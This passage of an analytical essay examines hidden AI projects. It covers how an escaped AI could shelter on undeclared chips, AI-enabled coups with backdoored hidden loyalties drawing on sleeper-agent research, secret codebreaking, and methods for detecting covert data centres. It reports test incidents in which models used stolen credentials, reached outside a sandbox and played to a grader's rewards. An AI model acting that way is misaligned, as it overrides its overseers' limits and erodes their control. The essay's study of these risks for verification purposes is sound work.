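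Ken Alibek, who later became a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, gave the best-known account of the cause of the release in his book *Biohazard* (1999). He wrote that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and their supervisor did not record this in the logbook. The next shift started the machines without a filter. Hours later a worker noticed, and that shift's supervisor shut the machines down. Several senior officers heard about it, but by Alibek's account nobody told the city or the defence ministry's headquarters in Moscow. Alibek did not work at the site and heard the story from others. His date for the release, 30 March, also conflicts with later scientific evidence that it happened on 2 April.

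Doctors in Sverdlovsk had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients. Soviet officials then blamed contaminated meat, and maintained this for more than a decade. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes that later showed the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the region at the time of the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it.

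Matthew Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and colleagues then travelled to the city and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line, in villages up to about 50 kilometres away.

Secrecy may not have caused the accident, since workers can forget a filter anywhere. Open laboratories have accidents too. A year earlier, smallpox virus from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. Doctors identified the disease within two weeks of her falling ill, and health officials, knowing they were dealing with smallpox, traced and vaccinated hundreds of people. The government published an inquiry.

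Sverdlovsk is therefore much better evidence about what happens after an accident than about how often accidents happen. It is also only one case, from a state that punished people for reporting bad news more than most states did. Delay is more worrying with AI. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the outbreak ended by itself while officials were denying it, but an escaped AI system might use those weeks to copy itself.

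### Could hidden chips shelter an escaped system?

To keep running after it escaped, a system would need a copy of its weights and enough chips to run them. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 19 H100s. Copying its 1,500 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over three hours.

At present, undeclared compute would make little difference to an escaped AI system, because one that could steal passwords or earn money could use ordinary commercial data centres. These have far more chips than any likely hidden site, and cloud companies usually don't monitor what their customers run.

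If an agreement put nearly all AI chips under monitoring, inspectors could look for an escaped system in every declared facility and shut it down there, but not in facilities they didn't know about. If between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s stayed hidden, as MIRI guesses, those chips could run roughly 500 to 26,000 copies of a model that size. An owner who found an unfamiliar program on illegal chips would also have good reason not to report it to the authorities.

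To get into a covert site from outside, an AI system would first have to find one that intelligence agencies had missed, and a careful owner would keep the site off the internet. It seems more likely that the system would start out in the hidden project or that someone would let it in. A government that could not build an advanced model might be glad to host one that had escaped from elsewhere, especially if it thought it could control the system.

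No publicly known incident comes close to this, and the idea that hidden chips could become a refuge for an escaped system remains conjecture. Mythos 5 opened accounts and used stolen credentials, and both skills would help an escaped system survive. But it did so to finish the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that it had coordinated with other AI systems.

### The case that hidden projects are safer

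A secret military site might contain its AI systems better than a company does. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. AISI had deliberately left internet access on for its test, as was its normal practice at the time. A weapons laboratory with guards and no outside connection would have prevented all of these incidents, however badly the models behaved. Its model would also not be exposed to millions of public users who might misuse it.

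Isolation is the best-supported part of this case, but it only helps while the owners maintain it. A project has to connect its system to outside computers if it wants to learn from other companies' models, control computers abroad or hack an enemy. In another AISI test, a model found a way to reach outside even though security specialists had set up the test. A mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This triggered a security alert, and AISI reported no damage.

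Rulers also want systems that obey them. A dictator who fears a coup has a stronger reason than most companies to insist on loyalty, and might refuse to give an AI any authority at all. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. A secret project would have no better methods unless it invented them. The experiment with o3 shows how a loyalty test could fail. A model that tracks what its grader rewards would look loyal as long as it expected a reward for loyalty.

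A shortage of chips is a better reason to expect less danger. A hidden project would probably take years to match the best open developers, and a weaker system would find it harder to deceive its owners or escape their control. The project could also copy published safety methods. But if it started from a downloaded model, its system might not be weak, and nobody knows how capable a system has to be before losing control of it becomes catastrophic.

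Companies that race to develop AI openly also cut corners. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of compute are putting pressure on the people who test new models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about, but concedes that they may detect tests more often than it believes. All the 2026 incidents happened at companies or institutes that publish their safety work, though this is partly because a secret project would not have reported one.

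The overall risk therefore depends on how many open projects each hidden one replaces. On the invented figures above, five open developers would together have about a 4% chance of losing control, compared with 2.7% for a single hidden project. A ban that stopped all five but left one hidden project would reduce the risk. If the ban stopped three and drove the other two into hiding, the risk would rise to about 5%, unless a shortage of chips kept their systems weak.

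## What could a government or faction do with a capability nobody knows it has?

People who keep full control of a secret AI system could still do great harm with it. They could read a rival's messages, break into its networks or try to seize power in their own country with few accomplices. Good historical evidence shows that secret codebreaking is valuable, while AI-enabled coups are so far only a forecast. A secret lead in AI is worth much less if its owner first has to use it to build factories and weapons, because other states can see those.

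### Codebreaking in the Second World War

The ability to break a code is valuable only while the other side keeps using that code. Germany encrypted much of its military radio traffic with a machine called Enigma. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park then read large parts of the traffic for most of the Second World War.

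Before attacking supply ships located from decrypted messages, the British often protected the secret by sending a reconnaissance plane for the crews to see, so that the Germans would blame the plane. German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure. Even so, the U-boat fleet in the Atlantic adopted a more complex version of the machine in February 1942, and Bletchley Park could not read its messages for about ten months. The public did not learn the full story until 1974.

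Britain had learned this caution from a mistake in 1927, when ministers read out decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union switched to a system that is unbreakable when used correctly, and Britain lost its best source on Soviet diplomacy.

Using a secret capability sparingly can bring more benefit overall because it stays secret for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that careful use of a broken code has a 2% chance each month of alerting the enemy, and that acting on every message has a 20% chance. The secret would last 50 months on average with careful use, but only five if every message were acted on. Acting on every message would therefore bring more total benefit only if it brought more than ten times as much each month.

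### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

AI companies published some of the weaknesses they found in 2026 and withheld others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in production. In November, Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the new "post-quantum" standards, which should withstand future quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers found that this attack takes far more computation than older ones against the current standards. It also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Anyone can read these results, so they give no government a secret advantage.

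The withheld findings are more like Enigma. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates.

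Two governments and two companies therefore agree that the weaknesses exist, but the public doesn't know what they are. The most careful guess comes from *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had published guidance on which encryption methods to remove and which could serve as a stopgap. From this, Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source told him one such curve was broken. But the NSA did not say this in its guidance, and national security systems are not supposed to use the methods listed for removal anyway. If Valsorda is right,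 the NSA revealed part of the secret by publishing guidance meant to protect people.

A weakness in encryption can be useful to a spy agency without putting bank accounts at risk. The standard attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. At 10¹⁵ steps per second, a data centre would need about 10¹⁶ years to find one key. A new method that needed only 2⁷⁰ steps would cut that to about two weeks. A government might devote that long to a foreign ministry's key, but a criminal would find easier ways to steal. These figures are illustrative, but they fit Whitehouse's remark that the threat would remain "the domain of national security".

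For some time, very few people knew of the weaknesses. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic had paused its AI cryptography research in October at the NSA's request, and that Google and OpenAI had paused theirs too (The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). If Anthropic paused after discovering the weaknesses, the NSA knew of them for at least a month before it warned the public. The sources also said that the NSA was considering a rule that would give it a "first look" at significant findings. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). No public evidence shows that it used the weaknesses to spy on anyone. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had found them long before the companies did, which only people with access to classified information could confirm.

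A first look would let the NSA exploit a flaw before anyone else knew how to fix it. US agencies already have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret, and Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy. The headline of Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) quotes the usual objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The objection is a good one here, since two companies found weaknesses independently. A foreign laboratory might do the same, so a government that relied on such a secret could lose it within months.

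Even a short head start could be valuable, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Switching to better encryption protects a victim's future messages but not the ones a rival has already recorded. How much a codebreaker gains therefore depends on how early the victim switched. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

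A secret ability to enter networks also loses value once defenders learn of it and fix the flaws it relies on. But the best models can already break into a realistic simulated company network unaided, and an attacker with a better hidden model could gain access to many real ones before anyone suspected it. Break-ins are harder to hide than codebreaking because an intruder may leave traces on the victim's computers, which someone decrypting a recorded message never touches.

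### Seizing power at home

A ruler or faction could also use a secret AI system against its own country. The fullest account of how this might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. The paper and AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) both begin with how coups work without AI. A person who wants to seize power needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officers to pass on orders and officials to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who controlled the Soviet army and the KGB tried to take over the state, but the commandos they wanted to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

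AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A small group could have a very capable system plan the operation, hack communications, write propaganda and watch officials for signs of dissent. Once armies use robots and autonomous drones in large numbers, the group could replace some of the soldiers too. Davidson and colleagues worry most about systems that obey one leader without regard to the law, and about a few people having exclusive access to capabilities nobody else can match.

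A government or faction could also give an AI system a hidden loyalty. The system would serve all its users normally until it had a chance to help the person it secretly worked for. Someone with access to the training process could create this loyalty by rewarding the model for helping that person in particular circumstances and for behaving normally otherwise. If the model later helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to the systems that an army or ministry used.

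Experiments support parts of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams look for a concealed aim in a model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and a skilled plotter might hide an aim better than these researchers did.

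These results help explain why secrecy makes a coup easier. Outside auditors cannot examine a model they have never heard of, legislators cannot ask who commands it, and courts and journalists cannot investigate it. Rival factions cannot prepare for an attack that uses it. The few people who do know about it may owe their jobs to the plotters, who chose them for their loyalty.

A hidden loyalty, however, is useful only if other people rely on the system, and a model kept in a secret laboratory has no control over troops. The greater danger is that insiders tamper with a model that the government openly buys and uses. Everyone would then know about the project but not its real purpose.

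Most armies still consist of people, which is a strong reason to doubt that AI could carry out a coup by itself soon, but it could help human plotters. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, so plotters try to make their victory look inevitable. An AI system could help them do this by controlling broadcasts and disrupting the government's communications, though they would still need some troops.

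Defenders may also have good AI. If a government, its opponents and several companies all have similar systems, none of them gains much, so a secret project would have to be well ahead of the others. That would be hard with fewer chips. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend spreading access among several institutions. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, which a model could do more reliably than an officer who is afraid to disobey. This training does not protect against a faction that secretly trains its own model.

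Plotters would also have to trust their system. If they replaced officials and soldiers with a misaligned AI, they would have removed the people who might have stopped it from taking power for itself. Cautious plotters might hold back for this reason, but desperate or overconfident ones might go ahead, and the attempted coup could then become an AI takeover.

### What if rivals only suspect a secret lead?

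A state can also cause a crisis by acting on a mistaken belief that a hidden project exists. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, considers when a country that is behind in AI might attack. The country has little reason to do so if AI brings advantages gradually, because it would lose more from a war than from waiting. Attacking first becomes more attractive if AI can suddenly give a rival decisive power.

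In simple terms, an attack looks worthwhile when

p × L > C

where *p* is the probability that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead, *L* is what the weaker state would lose if that happened, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If the loss would be twice the cost of a war, the state would need to be more than 50% sure. If the loss would be fifty times the cost, a suspicion of just over 2% would be enough. Secrecy makes it hard to push the suspicion that low. A government with no hidden project cannot easily prove it, because inspectors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

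The formula leaves out other choices, such as negotiating or gathering more intelligence, and a government with a 2% suspicion is more likely to build weapons than to start a war. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programmes. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers.

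Pruet and colleagues give an example of how AI could bring back such fears. Missile submarines deter a nuclear attack because an enemy cannot find them all. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of ordinary progress by 2040. A government that merely believed its submarines could now be found might put its other nuclear weapons on higher alert, which would make an accidental war more likely.

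The cryptography announcement of December 2026 produced a milder version of this reaction. Officials did not name a broken algorithm, but the price of bitcoin fell sharply, and the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main types of web encryption were affected. Google and Mozilla brought forward their moves to newer methods, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, told organisations to speed up theirs. Preparing for the worst was sensible in this case because the new encryption is useful anyway, but Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline.

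### Which uses need no build-up?

A decisive advantage would let one state impose its will on all the others. To gain one from a hidden project, a state would usually have to make physical things. An AI system might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but people would still have to obtain the metal, build the factory and teach soldiers to use the drones. A secret factory that made 1,000 drones a month and doubled its output every six months would take five years to reach a million a month, and by then it would need roughly a thousand times as much material. Other states would have a good chance of noticing long before that.

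| Use | What the owner has to build | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Reading encrypted messages | Perhaps a data centre | Acting too often on the messages |
| Breaking into networks | Little beyond the AI system | Traces on the victims' computers |
| Spreading propaganda | Accounts and an audience | Patterns across the accounts |
| Seizing power at home | Little, if the state already relies on AI | Accomplices, or an audit of the AI |
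| Tracking submarines | Sensors across large areas of sea | Purchases and ships laying equipment |
| Fielding a drone army | Factories, supplies and trained crews | Construction, purchases and exercises |

The first four uses need little new construction, so the argument about visible factories does not apply to them. Pruet and colleagues note that a rival may be unable to see discoveries made inside a small data centre. Of the four, a coup comes closest to giving the capability's owner lasting power, though only over one country at first. The new ruler would then control that country's existing army and factories.

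Secret knowledge rarely wins a war by itself. In May 1941, decrypted messages gave the British commander on Crete details of the coming German invasion, but his forces still lost the island. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces will depend mainly on how well they absorb it. Secrecy makes that harder because soldiers cannot train with a weapon they do not know about.

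Biological weapons are an exception to the argument about large factories, since a small laboratory could produce one that kills many people. But a state would struggle to gain power from a disease that might spread to its own population. The argument would also fail if a very advanced AI could invent a powerful new weapon that a small workshop could make in quantity. Nobody has shown that such a weapon is possible, or ruled it out.

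A hidden AI could also avoid a build-up by taking over machines that others had already built. This would be a particular danger under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which legal development continues and the world gains huge data centres and many robots. A smarter system developed in secret might hack some of them or persuade their operators to help it. If governments had instead stopped AI development and dismantled most advanced chip production, it would have far less to take over, and any new robot factory would stand out more.

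## How could a hidden data centre be found?

A large AI project needs thousands of chips, and the chips need a building, electricity and cooling. Outsiders can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and compare the number of chips sold with the number whose owners they know. These methods would probably reveal a site with 10,000 or more H100s if the owner had not tried to disguise it. They would often miss smaller sites, and they might miss a disguised site with 100,000. Inspectors who know of a site still have to work out what its chips are doing, and most of the tools for that are at the research stage.

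### What satellite pictures show

Anyone can buy satellite pictures of a site abroad without the host government's consent. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Data halls and warehouses are both usually very large buildings with flat, pale roofs, but trucks and loading bays around the edges suggest a warehouse. To recognise an AI data centre, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Designs vary between countries. In China, for example, substations are often indoors.

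The cooling equipment is the most informative of these, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch works out from the fans and dimensions of each unit how much heat it can remove, then calculates the power available to the computers:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow given in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

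Analysts can also use satellite pictures to study data centres in countries that would not welcome inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them with other evidence to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of electrical power for its computers and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100 chips.

Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment fails when the equipment is out of sight or an analyst misidentifies it. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

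A data centre is easier to spot while it is being built than when it is running. Pictures taken over many months show workers clearing the land, laying foundations and putting on a roof, and sometimes show where the racks of computers will go. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. A small data centre can go into an existing building, though, where there may be little construction to see.

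Epoch measures sites well, but it usually relies on news reports, company announcements, permits and other databases to find them. When it read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched that county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes it finds sites by accident. A search for a Meta data centre in Ohio, for example, turned up one belonging to Amazon and another to Microsoft. Nobody would announce a covert project, so analysts might have to search a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too ordinary for analysts to find this way.

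### Heat

A thermal satellite measures infrared radiation, so it could help show whether a building's equipment is running. SatVu, a British company, launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, and its pictures can distinguish objects 3.5 metres apart. SatVu sells such pictures, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims they can show when a data centre starts work, though only for sites that investors already know about. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal pictures of data centres as a subject for future research. Factories and power stations also give off heat, so analysts would need other evidence to identify a data centre.

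A data centre's heat is harder to trace when it is released into water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) explains that the HotSat-2 satellite doesn't measure the pair of infrared bands that scientists use to work out sea temperature accurately. The satellites that do measure them take much coarser images. Satellites have tracked warm water for up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant produces about 5,900 MW and releases the water at one point on the surface. An underwater data centre would release far less heat and could spread it out at depth. Analysts would have a better chance of noticing the ships and construction work needed to install it.

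### Electricity

AI chips often run around the clock, so a data centre's electricity use stays high at night, when most offices use little. An electricity company can see this in its records, but a foreign government would need the company's cooperation or a spy to get them. Steady use also doesn't prove that a site is a data centre, because aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use power steadily too. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW.

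A state could keep the site out of the grid's records by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, and 100,000 H100s need only about 130 MW. However, generators can be visible from the air. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for 15. A hostile state could refuse to allow such flights.

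Electricity records are most useful when combined with pictures. A building that looks like an ordinary workshop but uses as much power as a small town deserves a closer look. Parshall proposes combining grid readings with random inspections to find smaller sites.

Inspectors could also use vibration sensors to detect fans and compressors at a suspected underground site. The sensors would have to be close to the site, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data over the site's internal network.

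### How small a site can outsiders find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how well these methods could find data centres of different sizes. It concludes that outsiders could detect most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody had tried to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What looks similar | Detection without concealment |
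|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings | No distinctive outward sign |

Cooling is much of the reason that large hidden data centres are easier to find than small ones. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like those behind many shops.

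The main evidence for the 10 MW figure is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show where detection fails, because a program that recognises half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

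A search may also work less well than the success above 10 MW suggests. Suppose a program recognised every large data centre but wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000. In a region with a million buildings and one hidden site, it would flag the site and about 1,000 ordinary buildings. Analysts could rule out many of these with electricity records or better pictures, but they couldn't send inspectors to all of them quickly.

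Deliberate concealment makes data centres of every size harder to detect with certainty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They say nobody has studied concealment enough to be confident about the limits. A project with 500,000 H100s, like the one in Plan A, would need at least five sites to keep each within that range.

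The limit depends on electricity, so the amount of compute it corresponds to varies with the efficiency of the chips. A 10 MW site as efficient as Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to be would support about 12,000 H100-equivalents. One as efficient as Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia would support fewer than 5,000. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which chips do about 1.6 times as much work per unit of electricity each year. If that continued for three years, a 10 MW site could hold four times as much compute, but only if the project could get new chips.

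Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on what an agreement prohibits. Ten thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three years and one of 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training above each of these levels. Satellites could help enforce the loosest ban, at 10²⁷ FLOP, because a site too small to notice would take years to break it. They could do little to enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which such a site would exceed in little more than a day, and almost nothing to find clusters of just over 16 H100s.

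### Do the chip records add up?

Investigators can also try to trace all the chips that were sold. They do not need access to the suspected country to do this, because the companies that make and sell the chips hold many of the records.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixed group of other owners. The count is probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of the world total.

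Researchers can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located the facilities holding only 15% of the chips. This figure appears to date from November 2025, when the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 2.5 million of some 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026 and at 46% by 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79% for the later estimate. That is a lot for a research group that relies mostly on public sources, but perhaps half the world's AI compute is still at sites not in the database.

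Most untraced chips, meaning those whose owners researchers don't know, are probably not being deliberately hidden. Epoch AI's category of "other" owners includes dozens of small cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of data centres and advertises its services. Commercial developers also keep secrets, and Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that Meta has used a company called Wildcat LLC for one planned data centre. An investigator who treated every obscure owner as a suspect would mostly find businesses keeping their plans from competitors.

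Assuming that a traced chip cannot be hidden is the more dangerous mistake. A well-known company might own chips on paper while its government secretly uses some of them in a military laboratory. Records may also list smuggled servers under the foreign company that first bought them. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its main total for China and does not track which country each company's chips are in.

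Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the cluster could be larger because a state could also divert chips from a known owner. Epoch's totals are also too uncertain to reveal a gap of a million chips. Epoch estimates them from company revenue, analysts' reports and news stories, and its 90% interval for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Governments could account for chips much better if they made manufacturers hand over serial numbers and had inspectors count the chips, but no agreement requires this.

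### Watching the factories

New chips would be easier to track, because they depend on so few companies. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

Inspectors could record each processor when it left the production line, then check it again after testing, after packaging and when technicians installed it in a monitored data centre. If TSMC packaged 100,000 processors and only 95,000 arrived, someone would have to explain the missing 5,000. Inspectors could also compare processor counts with memory purchases. If a manufacturer bought enough memory for 100,000 processors but declared only 80,000 processors, it would have to show inspectors the unused memory.

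Counting memory is especially useful in China, where memory supply limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory for 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But China is expanding its memory production, and the ratio of Nvidia's usable memory to Huawei's should fall from 73 in 2026 to 11 in 2028. An agreement that monitored only TSMC and the three foreign memory makers would therefore miss a growing share of chips.

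Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking chips would work today if governments set it up, partly because governments could stop production at any factory that refused inspectors. Their paper leaves open how China and the United States would check each other's inspections. Tracking would not cover chips that a state had set aside before the agreement began.

### Chips that report their location

Timing a chip's replies to messages could help to show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

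A chip in a secret laboratory would probably be offline and so unable to respond. Investigators would then know which chip was missing and who had bought it, but not where it was. The method also requires chips that can keep the key secret, so it may not work for older ones.

The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters to protect advanced chips with a mechanism that helps to reveal illegal diversion. The Commerce Department could choose location signals, or it could accept company statements or inspections instead. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told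 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

On 8 December, Bloomberg reported that the House's annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). It was not yet law. The version that a House committee approved in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026) objects that this is too slow and that the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections, which would let owners prepare. Inspectors would learn much more from visits at random times.

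Even a strict version would cover only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would miss a secret American laboratory and do little about China's own chips.

### What is a known data centre doing?

A state might hide a forbidden training run inside a publicly known data centre. From outside, a data centre using a model to answer customers' questions looks much the same as one training a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that could tell the two apart. The checks are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

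| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Inspectors must trust the chip's design and manufacture | Some features exist, but not a full system |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips for analysis | The strongest versions need new hardware | Needs development |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Matching power to computation is difficult | Needs development |
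| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the evidence | Already in use |

Each layer could in principle verify an agreement without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. However, the three technical layers would probably be easy to get round today. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but engineers have not built many of these solutions or tested them against determined opponents.

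The technical layers all compare what an operator declares with what its chips did. If an operator declared enough work to keep its chips busy 60% of the time, but sensors showed that they were busy 90%, inspectors would ask about the difference. They could also rerun a randomly chosen part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted. If the results did not match, the operator had declared the wrong code or data. The trusted computer would have to keep the model secret, since companies do not want to give their weights to a rival's inspectors.

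### Reading a power meter

A power meter is one of the simplest sensors inspectors could install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows how one might reveal training without the operator's help. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results. Power use drops by roughly 30% during each pause, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips answering customers' questions don't share a rhythm like this, because requests arrive at irregular times.

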